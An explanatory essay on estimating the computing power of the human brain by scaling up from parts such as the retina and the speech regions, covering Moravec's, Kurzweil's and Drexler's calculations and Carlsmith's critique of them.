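# Estimating the hardware for human-level AI from the brain's speech regions

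## What does it mean to measure a brain in computer operations?

Estimates of the brain's computing power are estimates of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on them since at least the 1980s, because human-level AI needs a computer fast enough to run it. One method is to choose a task that both a computer program and some known part of the brain can do, then divide the computing the program needs by the share of the brain that does the task. This gives a figure for the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina in 1988, and the engineer Eric Drexler did it with speech recognition, among other tasks, in 2019. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving),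 calls this the functional method. A plainer name for its result is a "part-to-whole estimate." The main alternative is the mechanistic estimate, which is made by counting neurons and the signals between them and assigning a number of computer operations to each.

### Operations per second

A computer stores a floating-point number as a row of digits times a power of some base, as in scientific notation, where 6,020,000 is written 6.02 × 10^6. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on two such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine does each second. One GFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s, one TFLOP/s is 10^12 and one PFLOP/s is 10^15. Carlsmith puts the V100, a chip for AI work that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at roughly 100 TFLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which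 cost about a billion dollars, at 400 PFLOP/s.

Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single step a processor takes, such as adding two numbers, comparing two values, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another place in the program. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1977, was the standard for 1 MIPS. An instruction on one make of processor may do far more than an instruction on another, so by the mid-1980s people in the industry joked that MIPS stood for "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed". MIPS also can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because many instructions do no arithmetic. Carlsmith lists Moravec's "calculations per second" beside modern FLOP/s figures without converting them. This convention is rough, but it does little harm when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

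For forecasts, it is important to distinguish between training a model and running it. Most current AI programs are trained models, which contain a great many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer works through examples and changes these numbers until the outputs come out right. Running the model means using it afterwards. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 working at full speed would classify the image in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in a little over a day.

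A part-to-whole estimate uses the computation needed to run a model. It therefore estimates how big a computer would have to be to run a human-level program once somebody had one. Producing that program in a reasonable time may take a much bigger computer. Running and learning are harder to separate in the brain, which keeps learning while it works. Carlsmith counts learning among the tasks that a whole-brain figure has to cover, because learning new skills is something brains do. The computation needed to run a finished model includes nothing for learning, since the model's parameters no longer change.

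Besides fast arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory to hold the numbers and enough bandwidth, the rate at which numbers can travel from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If either falls short, those circuits sit idle. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's impression is that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in this sort of work. He assumes that memory and the other resources are available in the right amounts and estimates only the arithmetic required. As he points out, this means you can't tell from a FLOP/s figure alone whether a particular computer would be sufficient.

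A computer also needs suitable software, in which he includes trained models. Without it, even a machine with ample FLOP/s can't match any part of the brain, and writing or training the software may be by far the harder problem.

Measuring a brain in computer operations involves comparing its performance with a machine's. Given the same input, the machine must produce an equally good output in the same time. This doesn't require neurons to do floating-point arithmetic. One of Carlsmith's sample tasks is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. He excludes consciousness and anything else that isn't a matter of turning inputs into outputs.

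### Enough, necessary, or a simulation

Someone who puts the brain at 1 PFLOP/s may mean any of three things. The first is that 1 PFLOP/s is enough for a computer with the right program to do what the brain does. The second is that it is necessary, so no slower computer could do the same, whatever its program. The third is that a computer of that speed could simulate the brain's biology, cell by cell or even molecule by molecule. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between the first two with a bridge. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, you can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge like it, but you have learned little about the minimum number needed. Estimates for simulation tend to be far higher. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* summarises, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate 10^18 FLOP/s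 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for one that includes their metabolism. Drexler's claim that 1 PFLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity is of the first kind, so he and someone who says a simulation needs 10^25 FLOP/s could both be right.

Simulating a system part by part can take far more computation than the system itself performs. The V100 chip, for example, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked, and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick, would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, ran at about a million ticks a second. A program that simulated it transistor by transistor managed only about a thousand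 ticks a second, on a computer a thousand times faster than the original. Estimates based on brain simulations can't simply be reduced by the same factors, because transistors do not correspond to neurons in any simple way. Carlsmith also warns that adding up the computation for a system's parts without understanding the system can just as easily give an estimate that is too low.

Part-to-whole estimates are claims about how much computation is sufficient. A program that does a task with a given amount of computation proves that this amount is enough, but somebody may later write a program that needs less. One argument links such evidence to how much is necessary. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks about as efficiently as anything could, and those tasks to take up most of its resources. If so,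 a good estimate of the computation the brain does would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this argument.

### The brain in numbers

An average human brain weighs about 1,400 grams, fills about 1,350 cubic centimetres and runs on 15 to 25 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 review mostly about linking brains to computer networks, gives these averages second-hand. Individuals vary, and Carlsmith cites post-mortem weights from 1,017 to 2,021 grams, but a twofold difference matters very little for this estimate.

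Neurons do most of the brain's signalling, and they pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. The usual estimate is 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Language, perception and planning depend heavily on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the two large hemispheres. The cortex makes up most of the brain's tissue, but most of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the head that is best known for helping to coordinate movement.

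| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else | about 1 billion | about 1% | about 8% |

The cortical neuron count comes from *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review. The cerebellar count and the masses come from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, as cited by Carlsmith. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

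The 86 billion figure also comes from that 2009 study, in which Azevedo's group examined only four brains, all male (Goriely, 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count by the same technique that Goriely could find covered five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter on average (1,291 grams against 1,509), but among those five there was no clear link between weight and number of neurons, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that a different technique, which samples cells in intact tissue, gives some support to the 2009 numbers outside the cerebellum. A range of 61 to 99 billion neurons is safer to use than the single figure of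 86 billion.

When estimating the whole brain from one part, the part's share of the brain matters more than the brain's total, and that share depends heavily on the measure used. The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass, and it uses slightly less than a tenth of its energy. If a computer could do everything the cerebellum does, scaling up to the whole brain by neurons would multiply the computing power needed by 1.25, while scaling by mass would multiply it by nearly 10. For the retina, which is tiny, Carlsmith finds that the multiplier ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one scales by neurons, mass, energy or synapses.

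### From one part to the whole

The method comes down to one division:

whole-brain estimate = machine-task cost / brain fraction

The machine-task compute is the FLOP/s a program needs to do the task at human speed. The brain fraction is the share of the brain's resources used for the same task, however those resources are measured.

In an example with invented numbers, a program picks out familiar faces in live video as well as people can, and needs 10 GFLOP/s to keep up. The patch of cortex that recognises faces makes up 1% of the brain. The estimate for the whole brain is then 10^10 / 0.01 = 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1 TFLOP/s, a hundredth of what a V100 can do.

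An error in either input changes the estimate by the same factor. If the region is 0.1% of the brain, the estimate becomes 10 TFLOP/s. If a more efficient program can do the job with 1 GFLOP/s, the original estimate falls to 0.1 TFLOP/s. If each input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is a fairly ordinary uncertainty, the answer could lie anywhere from 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range. Errors in a region's share of the brain matter most when the region is small. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.5% doubles the estimate, while the same half-point change barely affects the estimate for a region that makes up half the brain.

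The division gives a sound figure only if the amount of computation assigned to the machine task and the fraction of the brain assigned to it are both right. Different programs use very different amounts of computation for the same task, so somebody has to choose one. Estimating the brain fraction requires knowing which tissue does the task and where that tissue ends, and then choosing how to measure it. The choice of measure affects the fraction, as the cerebellum showed.

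The program and the tissue must also do the same job. If the face patch registers mood, age and the direction of a glance as well as identity, while the program only supplies a name, then 10 GFLOP/s covers only part of the patch's work and the whole-brain estimate is too low. The estimate could also be too high if the program does more than a human brain has to, such as recognizing a million faces.

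Finally, the ratio of computing to tissue has to hold for the rest of the brain. In the face example, 990 of the 1,000 GFLOP/s represent tissue whose work the program does not imitate. Carlsmith has doubts about extending the ratio this way, about how much computing it takes to replicate a region's work in full, and, for the visual cortex, about what the region does. He therefore gives part-to-whole estimates less weight than mechanistic ones.

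## How did Moravec scale up from the retina to the whole brain?

Hans Moravec, who spent much of his career writing vision programs for robots, scaled up from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In the best-known version of the argument, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated one retina at 1,000 MIPS and a whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He kept that figure in his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* (1999).

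Physiologists understood the retina better than almost any other nervous tissue, partly because it lies at the edge of the brain, where they can reach it even in a living animal. Its job also looked simple compared with the rest of the brain's. Robot-vision researchers had already written programs for what seemed to be the same operations, so Moravec could compare the retina with those programs. He didn't claim that the retina was typical, and in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges with Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others, he said that he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational match for one. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

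### One retina in computer instructions

Light falls on the photoreceptors, which pass signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways, so the retina's output for one spot also depends on the spots around it. About a million ganglion cell fibres leave the eye as the optic nerve, each carrying signals about one small patch of the image.

Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement. To find an edge, a program can add up the brightness of the pixels in a patch and subtract the brightness of the pixels around it. To find a movement, it can compare the image with the one before. By his reckoning either job took a robot about 100 instructions. That is believable for a small patch, since fetching, weighting and adding 33 pixels comes to 99 instructions. He also took the retina to process about ten images a second, roughly the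 rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. The retina's total is then

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS.

The last two numbers could easily be higher. As Carlsmith notes, Moravec concedes in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Moravec's 2000 article also allows "a few hundred" instructions per detection. At 50 images a second and 300 instructions per detection, matching the retina would take 15,000 MIPS.

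The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made much the same calculation but assumed that the retina works faster. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he allowed about 100 additions for comparing a patch with its surroundings and assumed that the retina does this 100 times a second. Each ganglion cell's output then requires 10,000 additions a second, and a million cells require 10^10, ten times Moravec's figure.

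### Is the brain 100,000 times the size of the retina?

Moravec scaled up by size. He wrote that a human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should be equivalent to 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS. In the division set out earlier, the computation needed for the machine task is 10^9 instructions a second and the brain fraction is one part in 100,000.

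Moravec's dimensions for the retina don't quite give a factor of 100,000. He describes it as "less than a centimeter square and a half-millimeter thick". A full square centimetre of that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. Because he says "less than", the ratio could be higher, but to reach 100,000 the retina would have to be a square only 5.5 millimetres on a side.

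In 2000, Moravec instead described the retina as a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. A disc of that size has a volume of about 0.03 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain about 48,000 times larger. In the same article, he put a gram of rat brain at 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, a retina equivalent to 1,000 MIPS would weigh 0.02 grams. Carlsmith finds the same weight in a later article by Moravec, where the brain is 75,000 times heavier than the retina. Moravec rounded this ratio up to 100,000.

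Carlsmith also cites measurements from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that give a much bigger retina, with an area of 2,500 square millimetres, an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres and a weight of 0.4 grams, which is 20 times Moravec's figure. The brain then weighs less than 4,000 times as much as the retina, and this change alone lowers Moravec's estimate for the whole brain from 10^14 instructions a second to about 4 × 10^12.

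### Counting neurons instead

According to Moravec's article, the retina has about 100 million neurons. The usual figure for the whole brain is 86 billion, or 860 times as many. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 860 gives 860,000 MIPS, or a little under 10^12 instructions a second. Using Moravec's numbers for the retina, scaling by neuron count instead of volume changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred. With Sarpeshkar's larger retina, the two methods differ by only a factor of about four, which suggests that much of the gap comes from Moravec's small estimate of the retina's size.

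Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina works out to 10 instructions a second for each of its 100 million neurons. His 100 million MIPS for the brain works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the 100 billion neurons he assumed it has. Scaling by volume therefore allots an average brain neuron 100 times as much computing as a retinal one. He acknowledged that even 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. The figure was meant for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one.

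In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes three estimates he had made. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations a second. By the mid-1980s he had the retina figure of 10^9, which he scaled up by neuron count to 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

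The middle figure implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. If Moravec was already giving the retina 100 million, the brain would need a trillion, over ten times the modern count. Such numbers were in circulation at the time. Merkle, working from a textbook, gave the brain between 10^10 and 10^12 neurons, which made it 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. His estimate of 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second is a range only because the number of neurons was uncertain. With 86 billion neurons, Merkle's figure for the retina gives about 9 × 10^12 operations a second for the brain, and Moravec's gives 9 × 10^11. The remaining tenfold difference arises because Merkle used 100 images a second and Moravec used 10.

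Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 study of brain emulation, argued in the 1998 commentary for scaling by neuron count. He thought that retinal and brain tissue differ too much in structure to compare by volume. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small". This looks like a slip, since Sandberg's ratio implies that Moravec's total is 10 to 100 times too large.

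Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He suggested that a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

That last remark suggests counting synapses, which supports Moravec's total better than comparing volumes does. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, against 10^14 to 10^15 in the brain. The brain therefore has 100,000 to a million times as many, which scales Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina up to 10^14 to 10^15 instructions a second. But this support is weak, because Carlsmith couldn't tell where the figure of a billion came from.

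### Checking the result against chess and memory

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to match the speed at which Deep Blue's specialised chips evaluated chess positions. This is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the near-even match consistent with the estimate. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a summary of the argument, adds that hardly anyone else could manage that efficiency.

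Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were worth 10^16 instructions a second, the match would imply an efficiency of about one part in 3,000, which would also be hard to rule out for an activity as strange to the brain as chess. The match is slightly stronger evidence against low estimates. If the whole brain came to only 860,000 MIPS, Deep Blue had more than three times as much computing power as Kasparov and still only just beat him. But this wouldn't be absurd either, because Deep Blue won by examining huge numbers of move sequences, and a program that chose its moves more cleverly might have needed far less computing power.

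Moravec offered a second check, based on memory. Over several decades, computers had typically had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the ratio reflects what people want from computers. Moravec noted that computers have about this ratio because they have to work at human speed, and that machines built for other purposes have higher or lower ratios. The match also depends on the synapse count, since 10^15 synapses would make the memory ten times too large.

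### What does a retina program cost to run?

Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movement, but the retina does more than that. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each the output of its own circuit, while Carlsmith gives about 20 for humans. Some fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to a surface that is approaching than to one moving away. Some fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the delay in the photoreceptors. So 1,000 MIPS is at best enough for part of what the retina does.

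More recent programs attempt the harder task of predicting how often a particular ganglion cell will fire at each moment when an animal's retina is shown a film. The programs take the same film as input. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of them would need to cover a whole human retina. Both are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training.

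One model of the retina, published by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, is a three-layer network trained on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, where 1 would be a perfect match and the retina's own reliability was 0.8. Predicting one second of one cell's output takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. Most of that goes into the first layer, which processes the image, and many cells can share the result. Predicting 2,500 cells together therefore takes only slightly more, 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million ganglion cells of a human retina would take about 10^13 FLOP/s.

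The other comes from Eleanor Batty and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a two-layer network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimated that the network uses 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how many cells could share the network and assumed one, which puts the whole retina at 10^14 FLOP/s.

These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The assumption that ganglion cells can share a network affects the estimate as much as anything in the networks. If each human ganglion cell needed its own copy of the salamander network, the retina would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

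His results for the whole brain follow. The column for Moravec is in instructions a second and the other two are in FLOP/s.

| Scaling by | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
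| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The range for neurons reaches 10,000 because it allows for leaving out the photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's cells.

The table's estimates span eight orders of magnitude, five from the retina's computation and three from the scaling. Carlsmith treats the network columns as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He suspects that the networks use far more computation than the retina's job requires, since their designers chose their size and nobody had shown that a smaller network would fail. He was also struck by how little computation Moravec's version used. It leaves out some of the retina's functions, but he would be surprised if adding them increased the computation ten-thousandfold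 or more. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist he consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate.

Ordinary vision programs also suggest that the networks use more computation than necessary. EfficientNet-B2, which classifies images, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. That is half what the salamander network needs, even though EfficientNet-B2 processes colour images with 60 times as many input values. It doesn't do the retina's job, but it probably has to find edges to classify images.

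Meister's account of the retina also suggests that a smaller program might be enough. In his standard model, each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light around it over the last fraction of a second. The synapse to the ganglion cell then passes on increases and largely blocks decreases, and the ganglion cell adds up the signals from many bipolar cells. Researchers can explain most of the retina's known behaviour by changing the weights and, in some cases, adding amacrine cells, without modelling the inside of each neuron in detail.

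Such a model might need relatively little computation. If 30 million retinal neurons each combined 100 inputs 100 times a second, with one multiplication and one addition per input, the whole retina would take 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, but the result is 600 times Moravec's figure and less than a tenth of the salamander network's.

A model this simple may not be accurate enough. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, reports that two-layer models often work well for simple stimuli but that films of natural scenes seem to need at least three layers. Deep networks are the most successful models so far, partly because their many adjustable numbers let them fit almost any pattern. An early one, in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017), predicted responses almost as closely as a cell's own variability allows.

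Later tests have had worse results. The network in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) predicts the responses of 36 recorded cells with a median correlation of 0.42 and a best of 0.85, or 0.60 and 0.89 after correcting for noise in the recordings. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation in a cell's response, so for a typical cell the network doesn't yet match the retina, however much computation it uses.

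The test material is narrow as well. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) uses public recordings of 26 salamander cells responding to photographs jittered to imitate small eye movements. Films like these may leave out the patterns that an approaching or receding object produces. The two networks whose computation Carlsmith estimated were similarly limited. They processed small black-and-white images and didn't adjust to changing light, though Meister told him he didn't expect such adjustment to add much computation.

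## How does the speech-recognition comparison work?

Before Drexler turned to speech recognition, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate from hearing in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He used the work of Lloyd Watts, an engineer who estimated that a computer needs 10^11 calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person can. Kurzweil took the regions of auditory cortex responsible for this to hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^11 by 0.001 gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain, the same number as Moravec's. Because 0.1% is a minimum, this result is an upper limit. If those regions held 1% of the neurons, it would fall to 10^13.

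### What Watts's model did

In a crowded room, voices and noises reach each ear as one mixed sound, but a listener can usually follow a single speaker. *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007) describes software that separates such a mixture in stages. It first splits the sound into its component frequencies, as the cochlea in the inner ear does. It then works out features of each component, such as pitch and direction. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left and is slightly louder there, and the program uses both differences to work out direction. Finally, it groups components with similar features, so that one group might be a voice and another a siren.

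In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that the model covered about fifteen regions of the auditory system and that its results on hearing tests were very similar to people's. This is some evidence that the model and the brain were doing comparable work, at least on those tests. There is less evidence for the two numbers used in the division.

The 10^11 figure seems to have been a projection, since there was no finished program to measure when Kurzweil wrote. Watts recalls that between 1998 and 2002 his models of single components ran in real time on personal computers with 1 GHz processors, and Kurzweil credited the personal computers of 2005 with a little over 10^9 calculations a second. According to *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (Watts, 2012), the early models ran only in isolation, so a complete system would have needed more than one such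 computer. In 2007, Watts still expected a realistic model of the whole pathway to take until 2015 to 2020.

The 0.1% may be based on the wrong tissue. Clusters of cells in the brainstem, well below the cortex, compare the timing and loudness of sounds at the two ears. Kurzweil explains this later in his book, but he based his fraction on the auditory cortex, and Kurzweil (2006) placed all fifteen modelled regions there. The brainstem clusters are much smaller than the auditory cortex, so if they perform most of the functions the program imitates, the fraction should be smaller and the whole-brain estimate higher. A fraction of 0.01% would raise the estimate to 10^15.

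Kurzweil was reassured that other starting points gave similar answers. One was Moravec's estimate based on the retina. Another was a simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations a second. Kurzweil scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10^15 calculations a second. To be cautious, he used 10^16 in the rest of the book.

### Comparing two fractions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) based the comparison on transcribing speech instead of locating sounds. In this technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he mostly argues that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent, but one section considers whether a 1 PFLOP/s machine exceeds the "basic functional capacity" of the human brain. He chose 1 PFLOP/s because a laboratory could afford that much computing power. In 2017, Nvidia introduced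 a machine rated at 960 TFLOP/s for $150,000.

He asked because the answer affects how fast human-level software would run when it first arrived. If somebody wrote it while computers were still slower than brains, it would run slowly and might matter less at first. If computers were already faster, a situation he calls "hardware overhang", it could do human-level work at more than human speed from the start.

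Drexler sets up the calculation as a comparison between two fractions. One is the brain fraction, the share of the brain that the task would need. The other is the share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine that the task needs:

machine fraction = machine-task cost / 1 PFLOP/s

machine capacity relative to the brain = brain fraction / machine fraction

If a task takes up a thousandth of the brain but only a millionth of the machine, the machine has 1,000 times the brain's capacity. Dividing the machine's 1 PFLOP/s by 1,000 gives 1 TFLOP/s for the brain. The method used in the face-recognition example, dividing the computation the task needs on the machine by the fraction of the brain it uses, gives the same result.

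Drexler argues that fractions are useful because each compares like with like. He divides FLOP/s by FLOP/s and brain activity by brain activity, and treats the insides of both systems as black boxes. This avoids having to decide how many FLOP each biological event is worth, which mechanistic estimates require and which is hard to settle. Carlsmith's estimate for Open Philanthropy allows anything from 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse. Drexler thinks that using fractions also makes FLOP/s a less misleading measure. Two neural networks running on similar hardware face similar limits on memory bandwidth, so those limits roughly cancel when one network's FLOP/s is divided by the other's.

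The black-box approach still depends on biology, however, because it requires an estimate of how much of the brain the task would need. Most of the uncertainty is in that estimate.

### Immediate neural activity

Drexler defines the brain fraction using "immediate neural activity", the information processing in the brain that could be contributing to task performance at a given moment. He excludes the formation of long-term memories, which keeps the comparison with a trained model fair.

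The brain fraction is the activity a neural system would need to do the machine's task, divided by the activity of the whole brain at that moment. The first quantity is hypothetical because no real brain does only transcription. When someone listens to a sentence, the auditory cortex may also be registering the speaker's mood and accent while the rest of the brain works out a reply. Measuring all the activity that the sentence provokes would therefore give too large a fraction.

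In practice he estimates the fraction from the volume of cortex involved, which treats all brain tissue as equally active. He regards this as cautious. Brain scans show some regions becoming more active than others during a task, so the regions performing it probably account for a larger share of the brain's activity than of its volume. If a region with 1% of the volume were twice as active as average, it would account for 2% of the activity, and the estimate for the whole brain would be half as large.

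He compares this to a "mixture of experts", a neural network with many sub-networks and a gate that activates only a few of them for each input. Such a design can have 100 to 1,000 times the capacity of an ordinary network with little extra computation. If the brain works similarly, a machine wouldn't need enough FLOP/s to run all of it at once, but it would still need enough memory to store all of it.

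### The speech calculation

Deep Speech 2 is a neural network from the Chinese company Baidu that turns recorded English or Mandarin into text. According to Drexler, it can match or beat human accuracy and needs about 1 GFLOP/s to transcribe one stream of speech in real time. He cites the program's 2015 paper for this figure but doesn't show how he derived it, so it needs checking. A 1 PFLOP/s machine is a million times as fast, so one stream would use 10^-6 of its capacity, which is the machine fraction.

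For the brain, he supposes that the auditory and semantic cortex relevant to the task (semantic cortex deals with meaning) "probably comprises >1% of the human brain". He then supposes that a job equivalent to Deep Speech 2's would need 10% of that cortex. Multiplying the two gives the brain fraction:

0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3

The brain's capacity therefore comes out at 10^9 / 10^-3 = 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1 TFLOP/s, and the machine has 1,000 times that. Even a good video-game graphics card in 2017, which he puts at 10 TFLOP/s, had ten times the brain's estimated capacity.

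### What fraction would reverse the conclusion?

Drexler invites readers to try fractions other than his 10^-3, drawing on neuroscience, introspection and their own judgement, and to see whether any plausible value changes the answer. He thinks even loose limits on the fraction are enough to support his conclusion.

For speech, the machine fraction is one in a million, so the brain and the 1 PFLOP/s machine are equal if the brain fraction is also one in a million. If the brain fraction is larger, the machine exceeds the brain. A millionth of an average brain is about 1.35 cubic millimetres, roughly the size of a pinhead, or about 86,000 neurons. To conclude that the brain exceeds 1 PFLOP/s, you would have to believe that a piece of tissue this small could transcribe speech as well as Deep Speech 2. Drexler's fraction corresponds to 1.35 cubic centimetres, a thousand times as much.

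Put this way, the argument is quite persuasive, because the brain fraction could be wrong by a factor of several hundred without changing the conclusion. But the one-in-a-million threshold also depends on how much compute the machine needs for the task. If transcription took 30 GFLOP/s, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^-5, and a brain fraction about 30 times smaller than Drexler's would make the brain and the machine roughly equal. Two thirtyfold errors in the same direction are much easier to imagine than a single thousandfold error.

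### Image classification and translation

Drexler repeats the calculation for two other tasks, with these results:

| Task and program | Machine-task cost | Machine fraction | Brain fraction | Implied brain | Machine ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (Deep Speech 2) | 1 GFLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 10^12 FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| Classifying images (Inception) | 10 GFLOP/s | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 |
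| Translating text (Google's neural translation) | 100 GFLOP/s | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 |

Inception is a family of Google networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. Drexler assumes that human vision handles ten images a second, a rate that would require 10 GFLOP/s from Inception. He estimates that the visual cortex is more than 10% of the brain and assumes that extracting the features Inception uses would take 1% of that cortex, which gives a brain fraction of 10^-3.

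His choice of 0.001 is cautious by his own standards, since he considers it hard to argue for a fraction below 0.001 or above 0.1 for this kind of early visual processing. Using 0.1 would put the whole brain at only 10^11 FLOP/s. A different program could raise the estimate. ResNet-152, the image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP per image, would take 100 GFLOP/s at ten images a second. With the same fraction of 0.001, the brain would come to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the 1 PFLOP/s machine would be ten times as fast as the brain instead of a hundred times.

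For translation, he uses Google's 2016 neural system, whose output was reportedly close to human quality. One version translated between many pairs of languages and seemed to represent a sentence's meaning in a form independent of any of them. He takes this as a sign that the program did more than swap words, although he says nobody could measure how much more. Translating one sentence a second would require about 100 GFLOP/s. He thinks people might use as much as 1% of their immediate neural activity on the same part of the task, which covers vocabulary, grammar and idiom but not broader understanding.

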